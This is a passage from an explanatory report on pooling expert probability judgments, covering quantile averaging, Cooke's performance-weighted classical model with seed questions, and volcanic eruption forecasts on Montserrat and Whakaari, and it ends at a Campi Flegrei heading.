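Quantile averaging instead takes the average of the two 5th percentiles, the average of the two medians, and so on. The result is a single bell curve centred on 6% with a variance of 1, and its middle 90% runs from 4.4% to 7.6%. The combined forecast puts the chance of growth between 5% and 7% at 68%, although each economist put it at about 0.1%. The geometric pool produces the same curve in this example.

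Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that the variance of a quantile average never exceeds the average of the experts' own variances, so disagreement among experts, however large, adds no uncertainty to the combined forecast. He then compared quantile averaging with an equal-weight linear pool on 49 expert studies, using 580 test questions with known answers. At the 5% level, the quantile average failed a statistical test of accuracy in 28 studies, and the linear pool failed in two. Quantile averages were about twice as informative, but their narrow ranges often missed the true value. Their medians were typically off by 63% of the true value, compared with 43% for the linear pool.

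*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found the opposite in an earlier test on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation. The quantile average did better than the linear pool, both where the pool was overconfident and where it was underconfident.

The difference probably comes from the experts. Economic forecasters watch the same statistics and tend to make similar forecasts, so quantile averaging loses little of their disagreement. It also makes sense when each expert's distribution is about the right width but sits too high or too low, because opposite biases then cancel. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. By contrast, many experts' ranges in Cooke's studies did not overlap,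 and only 140 of the 530 experts passed the accuracy test on their own.

That last figure also helps explain why linear pools do well in practice even though they are underconfident in theory. If each expert's range is already wide enough to allow for their errors, the differences between experts make the pool too wide. But most experts give ranges that are too narrow, and the extra width makes up for it.

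According to *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023), an analyst can narrow a pool by trimming the outermost distributions or widen it by trimming the innermost ones. The paper also proposes an average that lies between the linear pool and the quantile average. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that trimmed pools have been better calibrated. These methods add a setting for the analyst to choose, and choosing it well requires past results.

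Quantile averaging is undisputed as a way to fill gaps between forecasts of different quantities. In Cooke's example, a plume of pollutant spreads as it drifts downwind. If experts have judged its width at 10 km and 20 km, averaging the quantiles gives a sensible distribution for 15 km, while a linear pool can give more uncertainty at 15 km than at 20 km.

Two economists whose growth forecasts differ by eight points probably have different ideas of what AI will do, and one of them may be right. The linear pool keeps both possibilities, whereas a finance ministry that planned for 6% growth would be preparing for an outcome neither economist expects.

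### Very small probabilities

The rules differ most when probabilities are small, where the evidence is also weakest. Baron and colleagues' point about the ends of the scale suggests that the mean will usually be too high. When the best estimate is 0.1%, careless answers can be far too high but only slightly too low. If 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is 0.6%, six times what nearly everyone said, while the geometric mean of odds stays at about 0.1%. Which forecast is better depends on whether the one expert made a mistake or knows something the others don't.

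The geometric mean has its own weakness, because it depends on distinctions that experts may be unable to make. If the lowest of the five forecasts had been 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the result would drop from 2.9% to 1.8%, yet few people can say whether they mean 0.01% or 0.1%. The problem is worse when an expert answers zero, because the analyst has to replace the zero with some small number. Replacing it with 0.1% would give 2.9%, while replacing it with one in a million would give 0.7%.

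Existing tests can't show which rule is better. Checking only whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% doesn't help, because Tammet and colleagues prove that the mean and geometric mean of any two estimates always fall on the same side. Proper scores can distinguish the rules, but only with many rare events to score. If all 80 questions in Baron and colleagues' test had been about events with a true chance of 1%, there would have been a 45% chance that none happened. In that case, a rule that always gave 0.1% would have scored better than one that always gave 1%.

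## How does weighting experts by tested performance work, and does it beat equal weighting?

Means, medians and quantile averages use only the experts' forecasts, so an inaccurate expert counts as much as an accurate one. Roger Cooke's classical model first tests the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, then gives those who do best more weight in a linear pool. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than 100 expert panels that have used the method, in fields from investment banking to aeronautics.

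### Seed questions

Cooke calls the test questions seed questions or calibration questions. Rothlisberger and colleagues used them in a study of what invasive species that arrived by ship had cost the US side of the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 41 target questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats would have landed in 2006 if the St Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean ships reach the lakes, had never opened. Nobody can observe that number. The experts also answered 13 seed questions about what did happen in 2006, including the size of the catch, before two government agencies published the figures.

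Seed questions should be close to the target questions, and experts should be unsure of the answers. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people and their performance on them doesn't predict their performance in their own field. Organisers instead draw seed questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data or unusual breakdowns of existing data. For each seed and target question, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and sometimes their 25th and 75th.

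### The calibration score

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. In effect, the expert predicts that 5% of true values will fall in the first interval, 45% in the second, 45% in the third and 5% in the fourth. With 10 seed questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5.

The analyst counts where the true values actually fell and computes

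*R* = 2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)]

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, each *s* is the observed share of true values in an interval, and each *p* is the expected share. An interval with no true values adds nothing. The part in brackets is the relative entropy, which measures how far the observed distribution is from the expected one and is zero when they match exactly.

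The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *R* at least this large by chance. With many seed questions, *R* follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which the analyst uses to calculate the probability. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Cooke prefers the name "statistical accuracy" because engineers tend to think that calibrating experts means adjusting their answers.

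Suppose three experts answer the same 10 seed questions. Expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so *R* is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.89), or about 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. Expert B's intervals contain 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four true values are outside the expert's 90% ranges. *R* is 6.2 and the score is 0.10. Expert C's intervals contain 4, 1, 1 and 4, so eight true values are outside the 90% ranges. *R* is 27.3 and the score is about 0.000005.

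The score is imprecise with so few questions. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on 10 questions, and an expert whose ranges contain all 10 true values, five on each side of the median, gets only 0.55. Expert B does worse under simple counting, since an expert with accurate 90% ranges would miss four or more of 10 true values only about 1% of the time. Expert B's calibration score is higher than that partly because it tests all four intervals at once, and partly because the chi-square curve is only approximate here. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that 10 questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but regards 10 as a compromise that keeps the burden on them bearable.

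### The information score

An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also scores how concentrated each answer is compared with a background distribution. Suppose a seed question asks how many days people spent fishing on a group of lakes in one year, and the true value and all the experts' percentiles range from 10 to 20 million. The analyst extends this range by a tenth of its width at each end, to 9 and 21 million, and uses a flat distribution over it as the background. If the experts are thinking in orders of magnitude, the analyst makes the background flat on a logarithmic scale instead.

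The expert's information on this question is

*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

where each *r* is the share of the background range that the interval covers. An expert who answers 12, 15 and 18 million splits the range into quarters, and scores 0.37. An expert who keeps the same median but halves the range, answering 13.5, 15 and 16.5, scores 0.95. Halving it again gives 1.56. The analyst averages these figures over all the seed questions to get the expert's information score.

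The true value affects an expert's information score only by helping to set the background range, so an expert can score high with narrow ranges around the wrong numbers. The score also depends on the other experts, because one extreme answer stretches the background range, which makes everyone else look more informative and shrinks the relative differences between them. Analysts can therefore compare information scores within a panel but not between panels.

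### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score if the calibration score is above a cutoff, and zero if it is below. The analyst then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The three experts' information scores in the table are invented. They differ by a factor of three, about as much as scores usually do within a real panel.

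| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 20% |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 1.8 | 0.000009 | 0.002% |

Expert C has the narrowest ranges but almost no influence, because expert B's calibration score is about 19,000 times C's and no realistic information score could make up for that. Information matters more between experts with similar calibration. If all three had the same information score, B's weight would be 11% instead of 20%.

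Suppose the target question is whether economic growth will exceed 5% a year in the 2040s, and experts A, B and C put the chance at 10%, 20% and 90%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 40%, while the weights in the table give 12%.

Analysts usually choose the cutoff by trying different values. They score the weighted pool from each cutoff on the seed questions as if it were another expert, then keep the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. With a cutoff just above 0.10, expert A would get all the weight. Analysts can instead fix the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05, or set it so low that every expert counts. A common variant, item weights, uses an expert's information on each question separately, so experts who give a wide range on one question lose influence only on that question.

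In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion. Two of the nine experts received all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. The expert with the narrowest ranges on the target questions had the worst calibration score and received no weight. On the seed questions, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.93 and the equal-weight pool 0.04. The two pools gave similar medians for the target questions, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

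### Do the weights reward honesty?

In theory, the weights reward honesty when there are many seed questions, because the cutoff makes them a proper scoring rule in the long run. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether this long-run property gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. With few questions, it may not. An expert who was sure that all 10 true values were inside their ranges could raise their calibration score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low.

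Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argues that rewarding honesty on each question and finding good forecasters are different aims. He gives the example of two people who forecast rain for 1,000 days, both saying 5% on 100 of the days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days marked 5%, 15% of those marked 15%, and so on. For the other, it never rains on days marked below 50% and always rains on days marked above 50%. Lower Brier scores are better, and the calibrated forecaster scores 0.17 while the other scores 0.08. Cooke takes this as a reason not to choose experts by adding up scores on single questions.

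The example can also support the opposite conclusion. A farmer who knew the second forecaster's record would prefer those forecasts because they separate wet days from dry ones without error. But someone who took the forecasts at face value would prepare for a 45% chance of rain on days when it never rained. Decision-makers who put experts' probabilities straight into a risk calculation also take them at face value, so the classical model's emphasis on calibration suits them.

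### Performance on the seed questions themselves

Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 studies in 2008 as the TU Delft database. Each study had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Several researchers outside Cooke's group then used the data to test the method on real panels.

Later studies followed a more uniform design. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analysed 33 of them, conducted between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In the typical study, the best expert's score was about 890,000 times the worst's. About two-thirds of the studies had at least two experts above 0.05, and roughly a fifth had none.

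The performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than the equal-weight pool in 32 of the 33 studies, or 31 with item weights. Its score was typically 3.4 times as high when each expert had one fixed weight and 3.9 times as high with item weights. Relying on the single best expert would also have beaten equal weighting, by a factor of 1.8. In a larger set of 58 studies, Cooke counts 53 in which performance weighting beat equal weighting.

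These results are weak evidence of how well the weights work on the target questions, because analysts chose the weights and the cutoff to do well on the same seed questions used to test them. Even if every expert were equally good, some would do better on the seed questions by luck, and a pool that gave them more weight would score better on those questions too. Clemen therefore wanted to know how the weights would do on new questions.

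### Performance on new questions

Organisers usually consult experts because the answers to the target questions won't become available, so analysts can rarely use those answers to test the weighting. Researchers later obtained them for only two of the 45 studies in the database. Analysts can instead use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the pool on the rest.

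Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict its answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures disagree with the published ones.

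Cooke also argues that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose that one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the weight of the other. The pooled chance of heads rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Removing a result always shifts weight toward the expert who thought it less likely, so the errors add up, whereas a new toss could go either way.

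The objection is sound, but the example also counts against weighting. A single coin toss changed the experts' relative weights from 1:1 to 4:1, although there was no reason to trust either expert more.

Instead of using Clemen's test, Cooke took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each study's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for forecasting the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of 26 comparisons. Chance alone would produce 20 or more wins about once in 200 tries. This assumes the comparisons are independent, but each study supplied two of them with the same experts. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani later tried nearly every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of the studies.

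Analysts can't tell good experts from bad ones if the training set is small, or good pools from bad ones if the test set is small. Colson and Cooke chose to train on 80% of the seed questions, because the weights are then fairly stable and similar to those the real study used. With 10 seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training, and the analyst averages the results over all of them.

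When trained on 80% of the questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed. A result at least this strong would have a probability of 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Training on 20% of the questions gave only 19 wins, which is consistent with chance, but every split that trained on half or more gave a significant result. Later data largely remove the concern that Colson and Cooke picked a favourable split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, kept the 80% split, added 16 studies, and found 42 wins in 49. If the first 33 results did not change, performance weights won in all 16 new studies.

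Performance weighting's advantage over equal weighting is much smaller on new questions. In the 33 studies, its combined score was 3.4 times that of equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights, but only about 1.4 times on new ones. The advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, the information score was about twice as high for performance weights, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. Across the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was lower for performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

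Cooke and colleagues consider the loss in calibration modest, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a score of only 0.5. But a test on two or three questions is too weak to identify most bad forecasters, so a score of 0.43 isn't strong evidence that the narrower ranges are reliable. People who most fear being surprised have some reason to prefer the equally weighted pool, with its wider ranges, while those who need ranges narrow enough to act on have some reason to prefer the performance-weighted one.

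The combined score determines the weights, so a fairer comparison would use a measure that does not directly affect them, such as how close a pool's median comes to the true value. Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weight median in 74% of 75 million forecasts of held-out questions. Many of those forecasts share the same experts and questions, so the number of independent tests is far smaller. A 1996 study at Delft found no significant difference between the two methods in how close their medians came to the true values.

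### How much do the medians improve?

Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a single best estimate, using 570 seed questions from the 49 studies. The simplest is to average the experts' medians. The other two combine the experts' full distributions, with either equal or performance weights, and take the median of the result.

One seed question asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A few very high answers pulled up the average, as with the starfish estimates on the Great Barrier Reef.

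Averaging experts' medians gives the same best estimate as quantile averaging. In these studies, its typical error was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight median and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted one. The paper describes the second figure as a 65% reduction, but going from the larger error to the smaller one is a 39% reduction. The two ratios imply that equal weighting's typical error was only about 13% larger than performance weighting's. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. Even the 13% probably overstates the benefit of performance weighting, because the weights were based on the same questions used to measure the errors.

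### Are the differences between experts real?

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) complain in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* that defenders of equal weights have had to do little more than raise doubts about performance weights. They turned the doubt into a testable claim, the random-expert hypothesis, which holds that experts in a panel score differently only by chance, such as through tiredness, distraction or the particular questions that came up.

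If that is true, it should not matter who gave which answer. The researchers tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, so that a "scrambled expert" might have one real expert's answer to question 1 and another's answer to question 2. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and scored every scrambled expert. When some members of a panel are reliably good and others are reliably bad, shuffling spreads the good and bad answers around, and the scrambled experts' scores are more alike than the real experts' scores.

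In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance would produce two or three such studies. Tests on other measures, such as the panel's best and worst scores, also rejected the hypothesis that experts' scores differ only by chance. The worst scores gave some of the clearest results, which suggests that seed questions identify persistently bad experts at least as well as good ones. The researchers estimated that the hypothesis might still hold in about a fifth of the panels, where weighting by performance would add only noise.

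They also argue that rejecting the hypothesis amounts to rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good. This goes too far, because equal weights could still do better if experts differ in lasting ways but 10 questions are too few to measure the differences well. Economists have long known about this problem. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight forecasts to minimise the expected error, but weights estimated from past data often do no better than a simple average.

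### Few seed questions and unstable weights

A short test makes it easy to mistake luck for skill. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain only 70% of true values. On 10 seed questions, this expert has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer, and may then score as well as expert A. An expert whose 90% ranges do contain 90% of true values has a 7% chance of missing three or more.

Weights based on few seed questions can also change sharply when the set of questions changes slightly. Colson and Cooke found that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. They concede that cross-validation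 supports the method in general but cannot support the particular weights in a given study.

Their defence is that real experts differ so much that a crude test is enough. When one expert's calibration score is hundreds of thousands of times another's, a threefold error rarely reverses their order. Colson and Cooke also found no correlation between the number of seed questions and how well performance weights did on new questions. This only weakly supports using few seed questions, because most of the 33 studies had about 10 and none had more than 17.

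The calibration score also assumes that an expert's hits and misses on the seed questions are independent. If several questions concern the same fishery, one mistaken idea can produce several misses, and the score is then too harsh. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction and tests it in simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions. A score that is too harsh on everyone can still give badly calibrated experts less weight if they are clearly worse than the others, so a more valid calibration score may not produce better weights.

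### Do seed questions resemble target questions?

In the Great Lakes study, the seed questions were about fish catches and visitor numbers that agencies had measured, while many target questions were about what the lakes would have been like without invasive species. An expert might know the published statistics well and still misjudge that counterfactual. Cross-validation can't detect this, because it trains and tests only on seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-validation results might not extend to the targets if experts' scores reflect something peculiar to the seed questions.

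Defenders of performance weighting point out that other ways of identifying good experts have done worse. Colson and Cooke cite a study in which weighting experts by scientific citations produced pooled judgments with unacceptably low calibration, and experts' rankings of one another have been a poor guide to performance. So a test on imperfect questions is probably the best basis available for organisers who want unequal weights. Whether it beats equal weighting depends on how closely the seed questions match the target questions, and the match may be especially poor for forecasts of AI's long-run effects. Colson and Cooke add that readers who don't find the seed questions relevant will reject the weights.

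### Weight on one or two experts

Choosing the cutoff to maximise the pool's score often leaves very few experts with any weight. One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies with fixed weights, and in 13 with item weights. In the 2026 simulations, almost all the weight went to one or two of the eight experts, whichever version of the calibration score the analyst used.

A client who pays for a panel of 12 may object to receiving one person's opinion. Cooke replies that giving experts zero weight does not mean rejecting them. Their answers still help to set the background range, their reasoning goes into the report, and the analyst can check how the result would change if a weighted expert dropped out. He also argues that when an expert gets no weight, a smaller group has already captured what that expert contributed. This is true of performance on the seed questions, but on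 the target questions the unweighted experts may be the only ones considering a possibility. If two economists expect growth of 2% and 10%, and the first scores modestly better on the seed questions, an optimised cutoff can remove 10% growth from the forecast.

The results on new questions nevertheless favour concentrating weight on one expert, at least when the panel includes someone very good. The combined score from performance weighting was typically twice that from equal weighting when the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times when several experts shared it. The best expert's quality mattered most. The typical ratio was 2.1 when that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 when it was below.

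Performance weighting can't make up for a lack of good experts. In a study of antibiotic resistance in Spain, the combined judgments had a calibration score of only about 0.00001 with equal weights and about 0.00004 with performance weights.

Some analysts give every expert some weight instead. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers a cutoff low enough to include everyone. Cooke says this isn't really consistent with the theory of proper scoring but has worked well in practice. Performance on the seed questions is somewhat worse with this approach, and its weights scored lower on calibration than equal weights in 30% of the 33 studies.

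### The case for equal weights

In the best-known case for equal weights, published in *Risk Analysis*, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Their argument applies to any scheme that imposes weights from outside, not only to the classical model. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, a theoretical paper from 2013, similarly notes that groups seldom recognise expertise fully, and sets out conditions under which unequal weights compare well with a plain average.

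Cooke (2015) responded in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. The classical model's data come from applied studies, and Cooke and his collaborators have done most of the analysis that favours it. An experiment could randomly vary the seed questions, the training or the weighting rule, and score the combined judgments on target questions with known answers.

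Hanea and colleagues agree with Cooke that past performance can guide future performance, and they would avoid weights based on anything else, such as self-ratings or citations. Forecasting tournaments also support the idea, since the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters stayed ahead in later years. Colson and Cooke regard that project as a form of performance weighting that gave zero weight to the 98% of participants who did not become superforecasters. But the project could judge people on a year of forecasts, all on the same kind of question they faced later, while a panel of specialists usually answers only about 10 seed questions in an afternoon.

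Equal weighting also saves the expense of seed questions, which require someone who knows the field well enough to write them and an analyst who can explain p-values and relative entropy to both the experts and the client. Equal weighting has been fairly safe in practice too. In the 33 studies, the equal-weight pool's calibration score never fell below about 0.04, even though most individual experts scored much lower.

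Equal weights are more vulnerable when a few panel members are very poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested panels of language models, using seed questions to estimate each model's reliability. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable models were added. Cooke's weights gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration, though they were not best on every measure. Human panels may behave similarly, which would fit the finding that scrambled panels have trouble reproducing the very worst scores. If so, seed questions may be useful largely because they identify which experts to leave out.

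Organisers who have already asked seed questions can run the cross-validation for their own panel. Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might choose equal weights for a study if performance weights score higher on the questions used to set them but lower on new ones. This happened in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego. The performance-weighted pool had a combined score of 0.61 on the full set of seed questions, against 0.36 for equal weights, but it scored lower than equal weights on new questions at every size of training set.

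## How well has expert elicitation done in volcanology?

Volcanologists forecast what a volcano will do over the next few days, weeks or months, so unlike most panels that use the classical model, they usually learn the answers to their target questions. Researchers can therefore test elicitation on the target questions themselves.

### Montserrat

Volcanologists turned to formal elicitation after a failure on another Caribbean island. In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe began to show signs of unrest, and the authorities moved a large population out for several months. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1902 eruption on nearby Martinique, which killed as many as 29,000 people. The expected eruption never came, the scientists quarrelled in public, and their field lost credibility. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, Aspinall (2006) recalls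 that this experience prompted a proposal to use the classical model in the next crisis.

That crisis began in July 1995, when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat became active after 400 years of quiet. The volcano takes up a third of the island, where about 12,000 people lived. Willy Aspinall recalled in a 2010 comment in *Nature*, reproduced in part by Curry (2015), that scientists disagreed about whether the first bursts of steam and ash meant a deadly explosion was coming. According to Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010), Aspinall argued in the comment that forcing a consensus in such cases can be counterproductive, and that advisers should put numbers on the uncertainty instead.

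Over the next ten years, more than 70 scientists and technical staff helped monitor the volcano, and nearly all of them took part in elicitations. They included local technicians, whose views Aspinall thinks a traditional hierarchy would have ignored. The organisers hurriedly wrote the seed questions in the first weeks. One asked roughly what a well-known evacuation had cost. Another asked what percentage of deaths had been caused worldwide by pyroclastic flows, which are fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. The questions tested how people reason about hazards more than what they knew about volcanoes, and Aspinall concedes that such a test is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like meteorology.

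On these questions the best expert received 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Aspinall could reduce the gap by scoring everyone as if they had answered fewer questions. Cutting the effective number of questions to a third lowered the ratio to 27 to 1, and the people commissioning a study usually find a smaller gap easier to accept. The change also widened the pooled ranges, because the outlying experts counted for more.

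The panel's probabilities went into an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences of events. Suppose the panel gave a 60% chance that the lava dome over the vent would keep growing, a 30% chance that a growing dome would collapse, and a 10% chance that a collapse would send a flow north. The chance of the whole sequence would be 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.8%. The public usually saw these trees without the uncertainty ranges, which Aspinall thought would confuse people.

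In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The first full risk assessment followed a meeting in Antigua that December, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory. The scientists debated each issue, including how much longer the eruption would last, before giving individual answers. They had the record of 167 earlier eruptions of the same type, which had lasted five years on average. The Montserrat eruption was still producing lava in early 2010, more than 14 years after it began.

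*Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes how the results reached officials. The UK government, which is responsible for the risks the volcano poses to the islanders, appointed a risk panel and later a scientific advisory committee. The committee usually met every six months and judged the probability of 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse, typically over the next 12 months. Analysts then combined these judgments with computer models and census data to estimate the chance that the volcano would kill a given number of people and each resident's chance of being killed in the next year. Officials liked a chart that compared each resident's risk with the risks of everyday hazards and jobs. In 2003 the committee showed how much a larger evacuation zone would reduce the risk. It published a short summary and a full technical report within a few weeks of each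 assessment.

It is hard to tell how much the committee's advice changed decisions, because the observatory gave the day-to-day guidance and officials did not formally tell the committee why they moved a boundary. Aspinall and Wadge could link few if any decisions to specific advice, although most decisions were consistent with the risks the committee had estimated.

### Scoring the Montserrat forecasts

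Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of the committee's forecasts against what the volcano did, using the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of a baseline)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as good as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The baseline forecast uses no information about the volcano's current state. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives the counts, and the row for other forecasts is calculated from them by subtraction.

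| Forecasts | Number | Beat the baseline | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 (81%) | 14 |
| Other | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 |
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) | 26 |

Both publications put the life-critical share at 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.

The Montserrat record is one of the few for elicited forecasts on real target questions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a count of successes ignores how large each success or failure was. Suppose a hazard strikes in one year out of ten, and a panel says 10% every year. The baseline's Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The panel scores 0.01 in each of the nine quiet years and 0.81 in the year the hazard strikes. Nine of its ten forecasts beat the baseline, but its average score is also 0.09, so it has no skill. If most of the life-critical events were rare, the committee could have collected many of its 61 successes in the same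 way. The average skill score would be a better measure than the count.

The 14 life-critical failures include some important scenarios. Aspinall interprets them as a sign of caution, meaning that the committee may have made the forgivable error of rating dangerous events as more likely than they were. Aspinall and Wadge also scored their own committee. The test can't show whether performance weights did better than equal weights would have, because it compares the pooled forecasts only with an uninformed baseline.

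Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had allowed for, and that the volcano killed nobody between June 1997 and 2014. Several later flows travelled towards populated areas and could easily have killed people if officials had not restricted access. This is good evidence that monitoring, advice and evacuation together worked, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities were accurate, since an exclusion zone protects people whether the panel said 10% or 40%.

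### Whakaari/White Island

Whakaari, also called White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that used to be a tourist attraction. In November 2019, GNS Science, the national geological institute, raised the volcano's alert level from 1 to 2. Level 2 is the highest level short of an eruption, but New Zealand's alert levels describe current activity and are not forecasts. The scientists who monitor the volcano forecast eruptions separately, by each giving a probability.

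On 2 December 2019, a team at GNS Science in New Zealand estimated the chance that Whakaari/White Island would erupt in the next four weeks and affect the area beyond the vent. GNS reported 8–14%. The lower figure was the median of the team's unweighted estimates, and the upper one was the 84th percentile. The volcano erupted on 9 December while tourists were on the island, and 22 people died.

Events with an 8% chance happen about one time in 12, so the eruption does not show that 8% was wrong. It is, however, evidence for higher estimates. Suppose that before the eruption you had favoured a true chance of 8% over one of 40% by ten to one. An eruption is five times as likely if the chance is 40%, so it would cut those odds to two to one. By the same reasoning, the eruption favours the team's 8% over an estimate based only on the volcano's record, because the frequency of eruptions since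 2011 implied a chance of about 5% in any four weeks.

Checking a low probability takes many forecasts. If the team had said 8% for each of 25 four-week periods, or about two years, it should have expected two eruptions. Five or more would have been surprising, with a probability of about 5%. But if the true chance were 16%, five or more eruptions would still happen only 37% of the time, so two years of forecasts would usually fail to expose an error that large. GNS has not routinely published its elicited probabilities, so outsiders cannot run even this weak test.

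A low probability of eruption can still mean a high risk to people. Under the 8% forecast for those four weeks, a guide who spent two hours a day on the island had about a 1 in 150 chance of being there when it erupted. Walton reported that in the later court case over safety failings, a GNS scientist testified that the eruption had been impossible to predict. The day and hour were impossible to predict, but a probability was enough to make a safety decision.

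After the eruption, GNS forecast the chance of another one within 24 hours, and these forecasts look too high. They were 50–60% on 12 December (Scoop, *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high*, 2019), 35–50% on 14 December and 20–40% by 18 December (Deligne, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, 2019). No further eruption came. Even the low ends of the daily ranges from 12 to 18 December implied at most a 9% chance of seven quiet days. By 6 January the forecast had fallen to 1–2% a day (Deligne, *Whakaari/White Island likelihood of future eruption*, 2020).

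The volcano's history supported a lower estimate. Only one of its four previous eruptive periods had included follow-on eruptions, with two in eight days. That rate gives a 22% chance of an eruption on any one day, and multiplying by the one-in-four chance of follow-on eruptions gives 5.5%. The scientists had good reason to go higher, because the ground was shaking strongly and magma seemed close to the surface. But they were used to forecasting over weeks or months, not 24 hours. They also knew that recovery teams' safety depended on their estimate, which may have pushed it up. A cautious decision-maker can get the same protection by setting a lower limit on acceptable risk, without distorting the forecast.

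### Campi Flegrei

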